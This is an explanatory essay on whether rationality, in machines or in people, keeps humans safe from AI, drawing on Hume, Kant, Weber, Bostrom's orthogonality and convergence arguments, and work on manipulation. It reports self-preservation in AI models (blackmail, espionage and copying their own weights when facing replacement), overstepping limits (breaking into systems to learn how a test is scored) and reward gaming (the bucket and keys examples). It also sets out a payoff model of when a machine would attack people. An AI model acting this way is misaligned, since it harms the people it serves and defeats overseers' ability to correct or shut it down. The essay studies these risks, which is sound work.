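# Human vulnerability to intelligent machines, and whether rationality can keep people safe

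## What does it mean to rely on rationality for safety?

People often expect reason to keep intelligent machines safe. Some expect the machines to be rational, believing that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see why it should do no harm. Others expect people to be rational enough to build the machines carefully, watch what they do and repair what goes wrong. Whether either expectation holds depends a good deal on what "rational" means, because the word covers several traits, and a person or machine can have some without the others.

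### The complaints desk

Suppose an electricity company puts an AI system in charge of customer service and tells it only to reduce the number of recorded complaints. The system could find out why so many bills are wrong and correct them. It could also reduce recorded complaints by moving the complaints form four menus deep, requiring a reference number that appears only on the paper bill, and making the page expire after ninety seconds. Companies were hiding forms long before AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this practice "sludge". *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains sludge as a deliberate effort to make an action harder than necessary so that people don't choose it.

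Nothing in the instruction favours correcting the bills over hiding the form. Great skill at finding means doesn't either, since both means work and hiding the form is probably cheaper. That skill is instrumental rationality, which is choosing effective means to one's ends without judging the ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates its limits with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. When he forms the intention to press the button, his desires, beliefs and intentions fit together perfectly. Whether he *ought* to press it is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about how to answer. He ought to if reasons for action come only from what a person wants, but presumably not if some ends are worth pursuing and others are not, whatever anyone wants.

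In Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), Jon Elster describes someone who tries to kill a man by sticking a pin through a doll. Elster considers the would-be killer irrational because of his belief about dolls. The wish to kill may be immoral, he says, but that is a separate matter. Better reasoning would correct the belief without removing the wish, which would make this person more likely to succeed in killing.

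Many considerations besides efficiency can affect a rational choice among means that would all work. Way's encyclopedia article *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a traveller going from London to Paris. Flying is the best way to get there, but it may be rational for her to take a slower route that lets her visit friends. Her reason for doing so comes from something else she cares about, and a system whose only end is a lower count has no other ends to give it such a reason. The company can add ends, such as accurate bills or satisfied customers. Each addition probably helps, but somebody has to think of it and put it in a form the system can measure.

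The sociologist Max Weber recognised another kind of rational action. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), an English translation of his work, he sorted social action into four types. People act from habit, from emotion, from calculation about ends and means (*zweckrational*), or from a conscious belief that something is worth doing for its own sake, whatever it achieves (*wertrational*). Weber's examples of the last type, value rationality, are people who follow duty, honour, beauty, a religious call or personal loyalty regardless of the consequences for themselves. A clerk is value-rational if she writes down every complaint because she thinks she owes a hearing to anyone with a grievance, and it would not occur to her to hide the form even in a month when her bonus depends on the count.

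Weber gives little support for the idea that value-rationality makes a machine safe. His examples of it include devotion to a cause "no matter in what it consists", so both a zealot and the clerk can be value-rational. He also observed that the more unconditionally a person serves a value, the less she considers the consequences. If a machine can hold a conscious belief at all, a system that treated a low complaint count as a sacred duty would fit this description fairly well.

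Weber's calculating type involves more than the means-end skill now called instrumental rationality. His calculating actor weighs the end, the means and the side effects, and weighs different ends against one another. By that standard, hiding the form looks like a poor choice, because the bills stay wrong, customers leave and the regulator starts asking questions. Weber called pursuing ends efficiently, with no relation to any fundamental value, "essentially only a limiting case". Computer scientists have built much of their field on something close to that limiting case. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the standard approach: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." In the formal models, the objective stays fixed however good the system gets at reaching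 it.

### Two guarantees

One guarantee people look for is that the machine's own rationality will restrain it. Instrumental rationality alone cannot guarantee this, because it takes the machine's ends as given. A sufficiently intelligent system might reason its way to better ends. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a general human capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do, and a machine with that capacity could consider whether its goals were worth pursuing. The best-known denial that intelligence brings better goals is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Alternatively, the machine might keep its ends and find that harming people is a bad way to pursue them. Way's point about human beings shows the problem with relying on this. If instrumental rationality is all there is to being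 rational in action, then it is rational to be moral only where morality is a good means to one's ends. A machine that behaved well on those terms would do so only while good behavior served its ends.

The other guarantee is that human rationality will restrain how people build and use machines. For example, a manager at the electricity company might notice that complaints have halved while the bills are as bad as ever, work out why, and change the instruction. This is reasonable to hope for, since managers do such things, but it requires quite a lot at once. She must have figures on both bills and complaints, draw the right conclusion from them, care more about the bills than about the target that determines her bonus, and have the authority to intervene.

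On Elster's account, a rational person takes the action that best serves her desires given her beliefs, bases those beliefs on the information she has, and gathers about the right amount of information before deciding. Each of these steps can go wrong. Wishful thinking can distort her beliefs, for example, and weakness of will can keep her from taking the action. Elster mentions a salesman whose addition mistakes keep coming out in his own favour, though he never intends them to. The manager might misread her complaint figures in the same way. Müller and Cannon note more generally that decision theory, the mathematical account of rational choice, describes how rational people should decide, and that people often decide otherwise.

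Institutions might make up for the weaknesses of the individuals in them. Weber wrote about the rationality of courts, offices and accounts, but Elster warns against confusing this with the rationality of persons. An office has what Weber called formal rationality when it runs on general, predictable rules. A company's complaints procedure can meet that standard even if the people who staff it don't want to hear complaints. A technological fix is an attempt to solve a social problem with technology and little or no change in how people behave. It doesn't remove the dependence on people by itself either, since somebody has to decide to build it and keep it switched on.

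People who trust a machine to act rationally have less reason to exercise their own judgment. If they are wrong about the machine's restraint, they can end up exercising less judgment just when they need it.

### Being vulnerable

Guarantees of safety matter because people are vulnerable. They can be harmed or wrongfully influenced through their bodies, minds, needs or dependence on others. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) argues that the needs and motives people acquired as they evolved made them "both mighty and vulnerable". He counts the destructive by-products of human intelligence, such as nuclear weapons, as part of that vulnerability.

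Most plainly, a machine that controls a car, a drug pump or a weapon can injure someone, and the victim's ability to reason makes no difference once it happens. Machines can also harm people who depend on them, though this is less visible. If an electricity company's customer runs a ventilator at home, a system that stops answering her can hurt her without touching her or telling her anything false. Even if she understood her situation perfectly and reasoned without error, she would still need the power to stay on.

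Openness to influence differs from the other vulnerabilities because people would have to protect themselves with the same judgement that makes them vulnerable. They form beliefs by trusting what others tell them, taking shortcuts, and letting fear or affection direct their attention, and they could hardly get through a day otherwise. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and the guarantee about people relies on that same faculty of judgement.

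### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation

Imagine that a customer calls to dispute her bill, and the AI system handling the call tends to act in ways that end it without a complaint. It could send her a dated photograph of her meter, show her the calculation and let her check it. It could threaten to cut off her supply. Or it could suggest, in a kindly voice, that she has seemed a little confused lately and that most people in her street manage to pay without any fuss.

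The photograph is rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, requires that such persuasion succeed only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The threat is coercion, which forcibly narrows her options. The kindly voice is manipulation, which influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

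*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations contain both. Its examples separate them more neatly than real conversations do. It describes a fitness coach who argues for exercise by citing proven health benefits, but the same coach could easily add a little shame in the next sentence.

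Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is, including whether it must be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal messages and framing tricks well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that it fits nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure badly, since the victim usually notices these and they still look like manipulation. The definition could be changed to require only that the intention behind the influence be hidden, but people who nag seldom hide what they want, so this change seems to cover only some of the cases. Other accounts treat manipulation as pressure, and these fit sludge better, because by her third expired page the customer knows that something is keeping her from complaining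 and it wears her down anyway.

The other argument concerns intention and is harder to apply to machines. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the account it calls the most influential, which treats manipulation as trickery. On that account, the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion, and it is not obvious that a complaints system takes anything to be a norm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reports a less demanding definition designed for such cases, on which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition at least distinguishes a systematic pattern of manipulation from an accident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reviews the proposals for defining intent, incentives, covertness and harm,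 finds no consensus, and concludes that nobody can rule out systems learning to manipulate people without the designers intending it.

If manipulation requires a human schemer, then a company whose system learned the kindly voice on its own has manipulated no one, which seems to excuse the company too easily. The broad definition allows for influence that is noticed or unplanned, and a narrower one would exclude some of the cases that worry people most. A similar question is whether manipulation must cause harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that the process of manipulation always wrongs a person, even if she ends up no worse off, because it fails to respect her ability to deliberate. They contrast this with Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.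 The customer who was talked out of a small but justified complaint was probably wronged by the process but not significantly harmed.

### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

If the system had been an ordinary program, an engineer could have searched its code for the line that moved the complaints form to learn why it had vanished, but many current systems have no such line. In the glossary, Montemayor distinguishes two historical approaches to AI, rule-following systems and neural networks that learn from data, and notes that today's techniques draw on both. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, belong mainly to the second approach.

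Developers make a language model by writing a training program and collecting an enormous amount of text. The program feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The program compares this prediction with what actually came next and shifts the weights very slightly to make the right answer more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further, for example by having people or other models score its answers and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more common. The model's manner with an angry customer comes from the text, the scores and the adjustments, not from a rule that someone typed in, so the company may learn what that manner is only by watching.

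A trained model tends to be inscrutable, meaning that nobody, including its makers, can reliably know why it produced a given output. The makers can read every weight, and they know the training procedure exactly because they wrote it, but they have no dependable way to get from billions of numbers to a statement such as "it discouraged her because complaints lower its score". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests that a system is less likely to influence people covertly if they understand how it operates, and people lack that understanding of trained models.

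### What a guarantee has to show

A guarantee rules something out, so one credible counterexample is enough to refute it. If a highly capable system could hide the complaints form, capability does not guarantee honest service, even if most such systems would correct the bills.

An argument that rationality does not guarantee safety does not show how likely disaster is, just as the fact that a seat belt does not guarantee survival in a crash does not show that drivers who wear one usually die. To estimate the probability of disaster, one would need to know how often the restraints fail, how badly, and what else could prevent harm when they do. Müller and Cannon separate the question of whether safety is guaranteed from the question of how likely disaster is. They reject the standard argument that superintelligent AI, meaning a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all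 intellectual tasks, threatens human survival. But they think that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they say that even those who think a risk of very great harm is very improbable should discuss it.

A good record doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the future either. If a company's system has never hidden a form, that is useful evidence of how the system behaves under the instructions and incentives it has had so far. But the record alone can't show whether the good behaviour would continue if the system were smarter or its target were harder to meet.

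## Do more intelligent machines come to have better goals?

A smarter complaints system would find more ways to lower the count. It might also recognize that the company wanted fewer complaints only because it wanted fewer wrong bills. People sometimes revise their goals like this. A man who has spent twenty years getting rich may decide that he was after the wrong thing, and he will usually say that he reached that conclusion by thinking. If thinking improves human goals, a machine that thinks much better than people might end up with much better goals, even if nobody gave it those goals.

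### Morality as a requirement of reason

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave this hope its most ambitious philosophical support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains, he argued that the supreme principle of morality, which he called the categorical imperative, is a principle of rationality. It forbids people, for example, to treat others merely as means or to act on a policy that they could not will as a law for everyone. Thomas Hobbes had also thought that reason requires morality, but only because morality helps people satisfy their desires. Kant's principle binds every rational agent whatever it desires, so it would bind even a machine with very odd desires. If Kant was right, all immoral actions are irrational, including a brilliantly planned swindle.

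Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 considered what the Kantian view that full rationality brings morality would mean if machines began to design ever more intelligent machines. If greater intelligence also brings greater rationality, the later machines should be as far above people morally as they are intellectually, and people could presumably expect decent treatment from them. Chalmers leaned towards the opposite view. He also saw a drawback in the Kantian one, since a machine that can reason its way to new values can reject the values its makers gave it.

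The hope that more intelligent machines will have better goals depends on intelligence, as engineers build and measure it, bringing with it the kind of rationality Kant had in mind. Kant's rational agent does much more than find means to ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an AI system would be a competent moral person in Kant's sense only if it saw itself as able to go beyond its instructions and as bound by universal standards that it imposes on itself. Such systems seem a long way off, and people might not recognise one, because a machine could merely imitate the behaviour. A system can get better at mathematics or at planning delivery routes without coming any closer to seeing itself in this way.

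Even a machine that met Kant's description might behave badly. He thought that only a holy or divine will would follow the moral law without fail. Human beings are rational agents too, but they experience the law as a constraint because they have other desires and can give in to them. Kant's arguments also don't seem to answer a sceptic who wants proof that moral requirements bind her at all, and a machine with no interest in morality would be in much the same position.

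### What reason can change

David Hume had argued decades earlier, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, that reason can't choose anyone's ends. Reason discovers how things are connected, especially what causes what. But learning that one thing causes another won't move a person who cares about neither. The impulse to act has to come from a desire or aversion, though reason can then direct it. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions". In his view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on the finger need not be making any mistake in reasoning.

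He allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist and when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in a judgement, and the desire goes away once the judgement is corrected. Someone who wants a fruit because she thinks it's delicious stops wanting it when she learns that it isn't.

This explains quite well why thinking so often seems to improve people's goals. The man who gave up getting rich may have believed that money would make him happy. If so, he corrected a belief about means, and his underlying desire stayed the same. Hume could also explain why reflection makes some people kinder. He thought that some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A woman who reflects on how she treats strangers and resolves to do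 better may be drawing on benevolence she already had. A machine without benevolence could follow every step of her reasoning and still act as before.

Philosophers have not settled the matter between Kant and Hume. For a guarantee of safety, though, it isn't enough that Kant *might* be right.

### Bostrom's two arguments

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned a view close to Hume's into a claim about machines, called the orthogonality thesis. His argument goes roughly as follows.

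1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends.
2. An agent can use this skill in the service of any goal.
3. Having more of the skill does not by itself force an agent to adopt one final goal instead of another.
4. So more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, accompany more or less any final goal.

A follower of Hume will accept the third premise. Bostrom meant it to hold even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs can motivate people on their own. He suggested that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. The words "more or less" allow for minor exceptions. A very unintelligent system couldn't hold a complicated goal in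 memory, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The first premise lets Bostrom avoid arguing with Kant. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is what makes a machine powerful. A Kantian can accept this whole argument, but she can't infer that a machine will become moral just because it has become better at planning.

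Bostrom's other argument concerns what machines with different goals would have in common. Its conclusion is instrumental convergence.

1. Certain things, such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and having resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
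3. Agents tend to pursue what they recognise as useful for their goals.
4. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, even if their final goals have little in common.

A machine can have such goals without loving life or fearing death. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people with all sorts of plans do it because not filing would get in the way. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a similar reason to keep running, since it will calculate fewer digits if somebody switches it off.

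A machine with a modest goal may still have an incentive to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the machine and it has no better use for the resources, it has no reason to stop.

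Bostrom attaches many qualifications to the convergence claim. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as something with its goals survives. An agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. More intelligence isn't always worth having. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock. And a machine with rivals of similar power may not benefit from grabbing resources, though whether people could bargain with a machine from a position of similar power is a separate question.

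### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it is very little help in predicting which goals intelligent machines will have. Bostrom himself says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

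Some arguments for AI catastrophe need a stronger version of the thesis. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes this version, which treats a machine's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals. If only a few of those goals are compatible with human survival, the machine will probably get one that isn't. But developers don't pick goals at random. They choose the text that a model learns from, reward some of its answers over others, and try to sell the result to people who would notice if it cared only about something useless to them.

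Bostrom also thought it was "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was reasonable in 2012, because a programmer who has to write the goal down can specify digits of pi briefly, but nobody knows how to specify kindness. Language models instead get their dispositions by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of kindness and very little about valuing only the digits of pi. So one reason for expecting bizarre goals is weaker than it was, although such goals remain possible.

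In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) uses the thesis to make a modest claim, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it will care about human welfare or have any particular aversion to power. To argue for a serious risk, he adds a separate premise, that it is hard to give a machine the goals one wants, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before putting it to work. He isn't sure whether this premise will turn out to be true.

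### Can a machine be clever enough to be dangerous and never question its goal?

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for catastrophe changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that such AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. They think both premises are true if read charitably, but the first is then about general intelligence, the sort people have but more of it, while the second is about merely instrumental intelligence. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

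They then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both parts of the argument. If it means general intelligence, they doubt orthogonality, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to reject that goal, and it would be strange if a far more intelligent mind could not.

It is doubtful that a machine with merely instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. Programs play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no conception of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to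 win the war. They see no principled reason why a machine that can widen its view like the general would not also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but somehow can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", which seems an arbitrary limit.

I think the best defence of Bostrom is to deny that his argument ever needed the line. The program can have every one of these thoughts, but the argument depends only on which ones affect what it does. A complaints system that hides the form is considering much more than bills, including how patient customers are and how far they will scroll, but only to work out whether the complaint count will go down. It can also ask whether it ought to have a different goal. If it judges the answer by the count, it will usually decide against changing,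 since it would do less to lower the count if it stopped caring about it. The general's case fits this reply better than it fits the objection, because she gives up the battle to win the war, and her skill as a general doesn't require her to ask whether the war is just.

Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply. They say one way to rescue the standard argument is to hold that no goal is better than any other, so reflection can't reveal better ones. They object that people who warn about AI haven't stated or defended such a view. But the reply doesn't depend on it. Some goals may really be better than others, and a machine may know which without being motivated to pursue them. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, and whether a machine that lacked motivation would be a danger to anyone. The first question is the old dispute between Kant and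 Hume. On the second, a machine that lacks moral motivation can still have other strong motivations, such as to win at Go.

Their observation that people revise their goals gives their argument some support. They note that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. A system with a single goal has no such conflicts, but one that has picked up many loosely fitting goals from human writing might have plenty, and greater intelligence could lead it to give up some of those goals. If a petty ambition conflicted with honesty, the system might drop either one. So it would be a mistake to assume either that a machine's goals will stay fixed however intelligent it becomes or that they will change for the better.

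### Does rationality lead to a search for power?

Several philosophers have recently questioned the step from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power is not one of them. AI Frontiers reports that Gallow finds "grains of truth" in the convergence thesis but rejects the idea that it makes catastrophe the default outcome.

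David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. This is a problem for the third premise of the convergence argument, because an agent with several goals may recognise that something is useful and still not pursue it. Showing that machines will want *some* power also falls far short of showing that they will seek enough to cause a catastrophe. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity.

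The bank example depends on Thorstad having scruples, so the question becomes whether machines will have them. A common answer is that they won't, because developers will fail to give machines the right goals. Thorstad grants that developers will fail to some degree. But a machine that valued green tea slightly too much would also have the wrong goals, and it would be no cause for worry. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that this harm hardly counted.

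Researchers do have examples of goals going wrong. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a model with a broad grasp of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. He illustrates this with Stuart Russell's story of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

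The answer shows that a model can recognise that a plan is monstrous when someone describes it and asks for an opinion. This is evidence against the idea that machines are too literal-minded to understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do halfway through a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question.

Tarsney uses mathematics to defend a limited version of the claim about power. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events, ending in one of at least three possible outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and follows the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he assigns the utilities at random, favouring no outcome in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with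 random utilities is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it.

Suppose, for example, that the agent can either commit to outcome C now or wait and choose between outcomes A and B later. To an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, leaving ties aside. Waiting is better if the favourite is A or B, which has a probability of two in three, so the observer should bet that the agent will keep its options open.

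If there is also a fourth outcome, D, and the agent must choose between keeping A and B open and keeping C and D open, the observer can only guess at random. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every set of options an agent might face, so in many situations the idea of power-seeking gives no prediction. The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that leaves all four outcomes open is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is therefore most reliable when people have the most to lose from it.

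Both the proof and the example assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know nothing about its goals. Tarsney calls the first assumption substantive. The second fits a hypothetical alien better than a language model, whose training gives us at least some idea of what to expect.

### What current systems do

Language models don't behave much like the paperclip machine. AI Frontiers observes that they "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind", and that they became good at reasoning largely by imitating people. Their goals in conversation seem vaguely human for the same reason. According to the article, this could change because developers train newer reasoning models further, rewarding long chains of reasoning that end in answers a computer can check, as in mathematics. The programs that taught themselves board games learned in a similar way, and human players found their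 strategies strange. The more a system's abilities come from this sort of training, the less we can infer about its goals from its imitation of people.

Imitating people isn't entirely reassuring in any case. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested language models in simulated scenarios where the models' goals came into conflict or something threatened their continued operation. According to Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, many leading models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies when they could have refused or complied harmlessly. Some acknowledged the ethical constraint and then violated it. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action, but these cases show that a model can state a moral rule and break it in the same episode. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o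 tested only whether a model could state a moral rule.

Researchers built these artificial scenarios to put models under pressure, and Sornette and colleagues mention experiments in which every available action involved some harm or broke some rule. Such experiments show what a model may do in that situation, but not how often a model doing office work would face it, so a high rate of blackmail in the tests would not mean a high rate elsewhere.

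It is also unclear what explains the blackmail. A machine that threatens someone to stay in operation is behaving as instrumental convergence would predict. Sornette and colleagues argue instead that the models blackmail because people in comparable positions have done so. In their account, models learn from the whole record of human dealings, which includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps as well as everyday cooperation. They argue that further training makes the cooperative patterns more prominent without removing the coercive ones, which can resurface when the stakes are high and there are few ways out. The tests, as they describe them, fit both explanations. Under either one, a machine can do harm without having an alien goal, and knowing a great deal about human morality doesn't reliably stop it from doing so.

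A machine may behave badly even when its survival isn't at stake. For example, a system that is taking a test might break into another company's computers just to find out how the test is scored. Students often wonder how their exams are marked, but very few break into a building to find out.

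## Would self-interest stop a powerful machine from harming people?

Conscience helps keep students from stealing marking schemes from the examiner's office, but so does self-interest. The university might expel them, and they have more to gain from finishing their degrees. Self-interest like this restrains many people who aren't especially good. If it also restrained machines, people could live safely beside a machine with bad goals, as long as harming people was a poor way for it to pursue those goals.

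### Why rivals make peace

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of peace among self-interested people in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people living without a government would be roughly equal in that any of them could kill any other. The weakest could kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. At first this equality encourages conflict, because two people who want the same thing can each hope to take it by force, and each has a reason to strike first. But nobody can expect to stay dominant for long, so fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life give everyone a reason to accept peace if the others will. Hobbes didn't trust promises alone to keep that peace, so he wanted a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke them.

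Hobbes saw that this reasoning wouldn't apply to someone whom nobody could threaten. He wrote that people agree to set up a ruler because none of them can rule the rest by force. A man with irresistible power would have no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes used this point to explain God's authority over human beings, but a machine that could defeat all of humanity without risk would be in the same position.

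In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described the conditions that make rules of justice useful, which philosophers call the circumstances of justice. Goods must be scarce, though not desperately so, and people must care about others, though less than about themselves. Hume also added a condition about power. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people, and the creatures could have no rights or property. As a real case, he cited Europeans in the Americas, who imagined that they stood this far above the people already living there and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. People would be in the position of the weaker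 creatures if they lived alongside a superintelligent machine.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier treated morality as a bargain. Rational agents who care only about their own advantage can often produce more together than apart, so they have reason to agree on how to divide the gains and to keep the agreement even when they could gain by breaking it. He argued that keeping it is rational because people can tell to some extent who is disposed to cooperate, and they exclude those who aren't. But the bargain covers only those who have something to offer. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities therefore fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. By the same reasoning, all humans would fall outside it if machines had nothing to gain from them.

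### Shylock's appeal

In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock, a Jewish moneylender, answers the Christians who despise him by listing what he has in common with them. He has eyes, hands and senses, eats the same food and catches the same diseases. "If you prick us, do we not bleed?" he asks. In *The Shylock Syndrome* (2016), David Lawrence, César Palacios-González and John Harris consider whether people and intelligent machines could appeal to each other in this way.

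Their argument begins with why Shylock's speech works. Shylock appeals to reciprocity, which means treating others as one would want to be treated, on the understanding that they can do the same. A Christian who hears him knows from his own case what pricking and poisoning do to a person, so he knows what he would be doing to Shylock, and Shylock knows the same about him. The appeal therefore depends on their shared nature, because that is how each knows what harms the other.

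A machine might be a person, able to think and be aware of itself, without sharing human vulnerabilities. It wouldn't bleed, and it might not mind pain, solitude or even being switched off. People and such machines might then not know what harms each other, and each could seriously harm the other while sincerely trying to follow the golden rule. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that the two might be unable to live peacefully in the same place. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could talk expresses a similar worry.

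Suppose a machine can stop for a month and then carry on exactly where it left off. If it treated people the way it would be content to be treated, it might cut off a town's electricity for a month to repair the lines. A customer who relies on a ventilator at home would die within hours.

Half of this worry, that machines wouldn't know what harms people, has weakened since 2016. Language models have learned from so many accounts of illness, injury and grief that they can describe such harm in detail. But Shylock's listeners share the weaknesses he describes, which gives them a reason to want a rule against exploiting those weaknesses, while a machine that knows all about poison but can't be poisoned has no such reason. The other half of the worry remains, since people still know very little about what would harm a machine, if anything would. Asking a language model may not help much, because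 it learned to talk about harm from people.

Shylock appeals to self-interest as well as fellow feeling. He asks whether people like him will not take revenge if others wrong them, and even a hearer who cares nothing for him has to consider that. Lawrence and colleagues also recognise a self-interested reason for restraint. A machine that depends on human industry for its electricity, spare parts and repairs has a reason to keep people alive for as long as it depends on them. This could protect people for quite a while, since making advanced computer chips takes a long chain of mines, factories and skilled workers. However, it protects only the people the machine needs, and only until machines can run the power stations and factories themselves.

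### When attacking pays

A simple model shows when a self-interested machine would stay at peace with people. Suppose peace is worth *c* to the machine, and define an attack as any attempt to permanently stop people from getting in its way. An attack succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the machine gains *g*. Otherwise, the machine loses *L*. The expected value of an attack is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and the machine does better to attack whenever this is more than *c*. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

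Suppose peace is worth 10 to the machine, a successful attack 100, and a failed one −100. If the machine has an even chance of winning, an attack is worth 50 − 50 = 0, so peace is the better choice even though a successful attack is worth ten times as much. If its chance of winning is 95%, an attack is worth 95 − 5 = 90, which is much better than peace.

The machine may also prefer to attack at even odds if it has little to lose. Suppose it keeps backups, so that it loses only 10 if an attack fails. An attack is then worth 50 − 5 = 45. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites tests that found similar behavior in language models. When the models learned that systems with different goals would replace them, some copied what they believed to be their own weights to other servers.

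In this model, attacking is the better choice when *p* is greater than (*c* + *L*)/(*g* + *L*). That threshold is 110/200, or 55%, for the machine without backups, and 20/110, or about 18%, for the one with backups. A machine that disliked risk would want better odds than these, but it wouldn't need to be certain of winning.

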